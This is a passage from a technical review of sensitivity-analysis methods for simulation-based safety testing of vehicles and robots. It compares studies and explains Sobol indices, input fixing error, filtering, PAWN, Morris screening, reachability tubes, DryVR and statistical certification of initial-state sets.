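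Both studies varied the physical parameters of the system, not its initial state. The 2026 study started the pole near upright and used the inverse of the total reward over 20 seconds as its output. That output measures how well the controller balances the pole but doesn't directly show whether the pole fell.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Initial states varied? | Safety outcome? | Interactions | Error bars on indices | Check with new runs |
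|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Capture quality | Dominant for capture | No | No |
| astro-tools | Yes | No | Negligible | Yes | No |
| Werling and colleagues | Yes, with other inputs | Yes, injury | Visible in plots | No indices | Local analysis of the design change |
| Khatun and colleagues | Yes, plus duration | Time to collision | Large | No | No |
| Hefele | No | No | Large in emergency braking | Yes | Yes, with fewer inputs |
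| Le Maitre and Prorok | No | Indirect measures | None found | Yes | Yes, without the main input |
| Holt and Calhoun | State at each step | No | Not reported | No | No |

Interactions were largest where the outcome depended on a threshold, such as whether the net reached the target or a driver had started to brake. They were small for the spacecraft's arrival point and for the cars' average behaviour in traffic. First-order indices alone would therefore have been adequate for some of these outputs but badly misleading for capture quality.

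Only three of the six studies that computed Sobol indices gave error bars. The missing error bars matter most in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Khatun and colleagues, which varied initial states and used outputs closely related to safety but published impossible or contradictory estimates. The two studies that repeated their analyses with new runs, by Hefele and by Le Maitre and Prorok, varied driver or controller settings. No study that computed Sobol indices for initial states over a whole run tested the ranking by fixing the leading input and measuring how much the variance or the number of failures fell.

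## Using the ranking in safety testing

A team that has ranked the starting variables can control the influential ones more tightly and stop varying the others. For the unsteered crop-row robot after one metre, a docking rail that halves the standard deviation of the starting heading removes 63 per cent of the variance in final distance, compared with 12 per cent for halving the standard deviation of the starting distance. Better measurement helps only if the vehicle acts on it, for example by not starting when its heading is more than five degrees off.

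Fixing the unimportant variables reduces the number of runs needed in later tests. With ten values of each variable, a grid over eight starting variables has 100 million points, while a grid over three has 1,000. But fixing variables will also make some runs give the wrong result, and the number of these errors depends on the total indices of the fixed variables.

### The error of fixing an input

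Jansen's formula, which estimates total indices from pairs of runs that differ only in X_i, also gives the error of fixing X_i. If Y′ is the outcome after a tester replaces X_i with an independent random value, the expected squared change is

E[(Y − Y′)²] = 2 · ST_i · Var(Y)

The factor of 2 appears because Y and Y′ are independent draws from the same distribution when the other inputs are held fixed, so their variances add.

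In practice, a tester fixes an input by picking one value and keeping it for every run. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007) proved in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis* that the expected error is the same if the tester draws that value at random. In their example, a product of eight factors, the fourth input has a total index of 0.010, and fixing it produces an average error of 2 per cent of the variance. Fixing the five weakest inputs together raises that error only to 2.2 per cent.

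The error for a particular value can differ considerably from the average. In the same example, it is 1 per cent at the best values but 4 per cent at the middle of the range, where most testers would fix the input. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing*, a 2022 study of a similar function with 21 inputs, found that fixing can cause large errors even when a preliminary analysis suggests otherwise. It also found that the number of inputs a tester can fix depends on the default values.

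A squared error of 2 per cent of the variance is also larger than it sounds, because its square root is about 14 per cent of the standard deviation. If the safety margin has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the typical change is 14 cm.

For the unsafe-event indicator, the squared change is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The formula therefore gives a probability:

P(verdict changes) = 2 · ST_i · p(1 − p)

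For the system that fails only when speed and heading are both in their top 10 per cent, p is 0.01 and each total index is 0.91, so the formula gives 2 × 0.909 × 0.0099 = 0.018. The same result follows from multiplying the probability that the heading is in its top tenth, 0.1, by the probability that exactly one of the two speeds, actual and fixed, is in its top tenth, 0.18. Fixing the speed at a random value therefore gives a wrong verdict nearly twice as often as the system fails.

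| Speed fixed | Chance of picking such a value | Failure rate in the tests | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below its top tenth | 90% | 0 | 1% |
| In its top tenth | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Average | | 1% | 1.8% |

The failure rate is correct when averaged over all choices of fixed speed, but no single choice gives that rate. Nine in ten choices make the system look perfectly safe. The rest produce many false alarms but miss no failures, so a tester who knows which end of an input's range is dangerous can fix the input there to err on the safe side.

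On average, half of the wrong verdicts are missed failures, so for a rare failure the total index is roughly the share of failures that the reduced tests will miss. A tester who can accept missing 1 per cent of failures needs a total index below 0.01 for the failure event itself. A low index for the margin isn't enough, because an input that causes every failure can still have a small index for the margin. The tester can check an input by taking 300 failed runs, redrawing only that input and rerunning them. If all 300 still fail, the index is below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. At p = 0.01, finding 300 failures takes about 30,000 ordinary runs.

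All of this assumes independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the total index gives only a lower limit on the error from fixing an input, as *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) explains, and the actual error can be much larger. In the earlier example of a car whose margin is its gap minus its speed, speed has a total index of 0.95 at a correlation of 0.9, so the formula predicts an average squared error of 1.9 times the margin's variance. The actual error is 10 times the variance, because the tests combine the fixed speed with gaps that drivers would rarely leave at that speed.

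### What the indices leave out

The indices contain only squared quantities, so they don't show the direction of an effect. Speed would have the same index if low speeds caused the failures instead of high ones. The indices also don't show where the unsafe starting states are. In the speed and heading example, the failures could move to any other tenth of each range without changing any index.

The indices are also averages over the whole input distribution, so they give no information about the worst run. Even a perfectly accurate index doesn't prove that any starting state is safe. Testers need other methods to find the worst run or prove that a starting state is safe, and several of these methods can reuse the same runs.

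### Comparing failed and safe runs

Monte Carlo filtering needs no new runs. It divides the existing ones into failures and passes, then compares the distribution of each input in the two groups. In the speed and heading example, 1,000 random runs produce about ten failures, all with speeds in the top tenth. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of speed in the two groups is about 0.91. With ten failures, any gap above about 0.43 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Filtering thus identifies high speed as a cause of failure, although speed has a first-order index of only 0.09.

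Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues made this kind of comparison for automatic emergency braking in *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation* (2023). They simulated a car approaching a bicycle that crosses the road from behind an obstacle. They varied seven inputs uniformly over 4,000 runs, and the car failed to stop in time in 30 per cent of them. Failures became more common than successes above about 30 km/h for the bicycle and 48 km/h for the car.

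They also simulated 54 tests based on the protocol of the European car safety programme Euro NCAP. Only ten failed, and the car overshot the expected point of impact by at most 2.71 m, compared with 6.84 m in the larger study. The protocol's bicycle always travels at 15 km/h, so those tests could not detect failures caused by fast bicycles. However, the 30 per cent is not an estimate of the failure rate on real roads, because sampling speeds uniformly from 10 to 40 km/h produces far more fast bicycles than most streets have.

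Filtering one input at a time misses some causes that depend on a combination of inputs. For example, the two robots on a circular track collide only when they start close together. A scatter plot of their starting positions would show this pattern immediately, but a system with eight variables has 28 such plots.

PAWN, a method that Pianosi and Wagener introduced in 2015, compares distributions of the output instead. For each value x of an input, it computes

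KS(x) = max over y of |F(y) − F(y | X_i = x)|

Here F(y) is the share of all runs with an output of at most y, and F(y | X_i = x) is the same share among runs where X_i = x. In practice, the analyst divides the input's range into intervals and takes the median or maximum of KS over them. PAWN works on ordinary runs and can detect an input that a first-order Sobol index would miss because it changes only the spread of the output.

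With 20 intervals, Coppola and colleagues found median indices of 0.365 for bicycle speed, 0.320 for car speed and 0.113 for road slope. The other four inputs scored no higher than a dummy input, which has no effect and so serves as a check on sampling error. In the failed part of the output range alone, car speed ranked above bicycle speed. The index values settled after about 3,500 runs, but 1,500 were enough to rank the three influential inputs.

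PAWN is of little use here unless the output is continuous. For a yes-or-no output, KS(x) is the difference between the failure rate at x and the overall failure rate. In the speed and heading example, KS(x) is 0.09 in the top tenth of speeds and 0.01 everywhere else, so the median is 0.01 and speed looks unimportant. Analysts should apply PAWN to the safety margin and report the maximum KS(x) as well as the median.

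### Screening many inputs with few runs

Morris screening, which Max Morris published in 1991, takes less computation than estimating Sobol indices. It starts from a random state and changes one input at a time by a fixed step, keeping each change as it moves on to the next input. Each change in the output, divided by the step, is an elementary effect. After repeating this from several random starts, the analyst averages the absolute values of each input's effects to measure its overall influence. A high standard deviation in the signed effects indicates that the input interacts with others or acts nonlinearly.

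Morris screening takes r(d + 1) runs for d inputs and r starts, or 90 runs for eight inputs and ten starts. It uses the absolute values of the elementary effects because positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, if Y = X1·X2 and both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the elementary effect of X1 equals X2. These effects average zero, but their absolute values average 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.58. Morris screening therefore detects X1, even though its first-order Sobol index is zero.

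The method gives a rough ranking of the initial conditions and doesn't measure their shares of variance. It is also a poor way to study rare failures directly, since 90 random runs contain less than one failure on average when the probability of failure is 0.01.

If the simulator supplies derivatives, an analyst can combine the upper limit on the total index, given earlier for uniform inputs, with a lower one. For a normally distributed input with standard deviation σ,

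σ²·(E[∂f/∂X_i])² / Var(Y) ≤ ST_i ≤ σ²·E[(∂f/∂X_i)²] / Var(Y)

The lower limit is a simple case of a result by Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*. If the lower limit is high, the analyst must keep the input. In the earlier example Y = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, the derivative with respect to X1 is 1 + X2. Its mean is 1, its mean square is 2 and Var(Y) is 3, so the total index lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and its true value is 2/3.

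*Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs* (Cleaves, Alexanderian and colleagues, 2019) extends the upper limit to a whole run by integrating the squared derivative and the variance over time. It also shows that a modest sample is enough when the squared derivatives vary little. A vehicle that brakes suddenly in some runs but not others is unlikely to meet that condition.

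### Covering a whole set of starting states

The methods so far test individual starting states and leave the states between them untested. Derivatives can cover those states. For the unsteered robot, the distance from the centreline after t metres changes by 1 cm for each centimetre of starting distance and by t metres for each radian of heading. A single run from the centre therefore shows that every robot starting within 5 cm of the centreline and 0.1 radians of straight ahead stays within 15 cm of the centreline over the first metre. All these starts are safe over that distance because the stems are 22.8 cm from the centreline.

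Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Along with each trajectory, the simulator computes a matrix s(t) of derivatives of the current state with respect to the initial state. It begins as the identity matrix and follows

ds/dt = J(t)·s

where J(t) contains the derivatives of the equations of motion along the trajectory. If the run covers starting states up to a distance ε away, the algorithm draws a tube of radius ‖s(t)‖·ε around it. The system is unsafe if a trajectory enters the unsafe set, and safe if no tube touches it. If only a tube touches it, the algorithm divides that part of the initial set into smaller boxes and tries again. It stops with the answer "uncertain" once the tubes are thinner than a chosen tolerance.

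They tested it on a linear system with 50 state variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. One trajectory was enough to prove safety. When they moved the unsafe set slightly, the result was uncertain after 25 trajectories with a tolerance of 0.1, but they found a failure after 63 trajectories with a tolerance of 0.01.

The tube radius is exact for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, its error is proportional to ε², with a constant that is usually unknown, so Donzé and Maler did not obtain a formal proof for their two nonlinear circuits. Switching between control modes also makes the derivatives jump. Donzé and Maler give a formula for the jump, but it fails if a trajectory only grazes the switching boundary.

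Halving a box along each of n starting variables produces 2^n smaller boxes, which is 256 for eight variables and 8 for three. A tester could use a Sobol ranking to halve the boxes only along the influential variables and leave the others at full width. Because no variable is fixed at a single value, the tubes would still cover every starting state, although a variable with a small index might need splitting too.

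DryVR, a tool that Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) describe in *DRYVR*, doesn't need the equations of motion. It treats the vehicle's motion as a black box but requires a known graph of its control modes and the times at which it can switch between them. For each mode, it learns two constants, K and γ, from simulated pairs of trajectories so that

distance at time t ≤ (distance at the start) · K·e^(γt)

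Taking logarithms turns this bound into a straight line above all the data points, and linear programming can find that line. DryVR then widens each simulated trajectory by the bound and checks whether the widened trajectory overlaps the unsafe set, splitting the initial set where necessary.

With more than 20 training runs, the learned limit held for over 99.9 per cent of points in new simulations. In an overtaking scenario, the passing car started between positions −1 and 1. When the other car started between 14 and 16, DryVR took about three and a half minutes on a laptop to confirm that the cars stayed apart. When the other car started between 4 and 6.5, DryVR took about two and a half minutes to find a collision.

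The safety result is only as reliable as the learned limit. The theory requires 691 independent points for 99.9 per cent confidence that the limit fails for less than 1 per cent of points, and points along the same trajectory are not independent. The exponential also grows quickly, and Fan and colleagues found that a γ of 2 or more makes the result very conservative. DryVR assumes that the same start in the same mode always produces the same trajectory, so it can't be applied directly to a robot with random perception errors.

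### Certifying a set of initial states

Statistical certification allows a small probability of failure and puts an upper limit on it. The simplest version uses ordinary random runs. If none of 3,000 runs fails, the failure probability is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many starting variables there are.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, try to get a tighter limit from the same number of runs. They begin with a set of starting states that a simplified model predicts to be safe. A Gaussian process then searches a more realistic simulator for the part of that set where failures occur. The final importance sample draws a share α of its starting states from this dangerous region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No failure's weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so a dangerous region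 that the search missed can't have an unlimited effect on the estimate. With N runs and confidence 1 − β, the upper limit on the failure probability is

mean + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where the mean and the variance V are those of the weighted failures.

The first test involved a car that must brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². About 0.85 per cent of the supposedly safe starts led to a collision, nearly all of them near the edge of the set. The gap between the limit and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. This faster rate can't continue forever, because the sample always includes some safe starts, which keep V above zero.

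The gain was much smaller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a million runs and β of one in a million, the new limit was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for ordinary sampling and a true value of about 1.37 per cent. The Gaussian process had missed some of the failures.

Such a certificate applies to the simulator and to the chosen distribution of starting states. It puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't rule out any particular failure.

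### An order of use

A sensible sequence starts with the cheapest methods and leaves the certificate until the design is final:

1. **Screen a long list.** With more than about ten starting variables, Morris screening on the safety margin shows which ones deserve attention. With fewer, the tester can skip it.
2. **Run a few thousand varied starts.** Filtering and PAWN then show the direction of each effect and roughly where the failures are. This should come before the Sobol indices because it may reveal separate kinds of failure that need separate analyses. The same runs can also train a surrogate.
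3. **Compute total indices for both the margin and the event.** The tester can then fix variables whose event index is close to zero, at a dangerous value if there is one.
4. **Search the remaining variables for failures.** Trajectory derivatives or DryVR can cover whole sets of starting states if the vehicle meets their assumptions. Otherwise, importance sampling can concentrate on the dangerous region.
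5. **Change the vehicle or restrict its starting states, then repeat the analysis.** Any such change can alter the ranking, so a variable that was safe to fix before may no longer be.
6. **Certify the final design with new runs in which every starting variable varies.** If some variables stayed fixed, the certificate would leave out the failures they cause. If the tester reused the runs that guided the design, the estimated failure rate could be too low.
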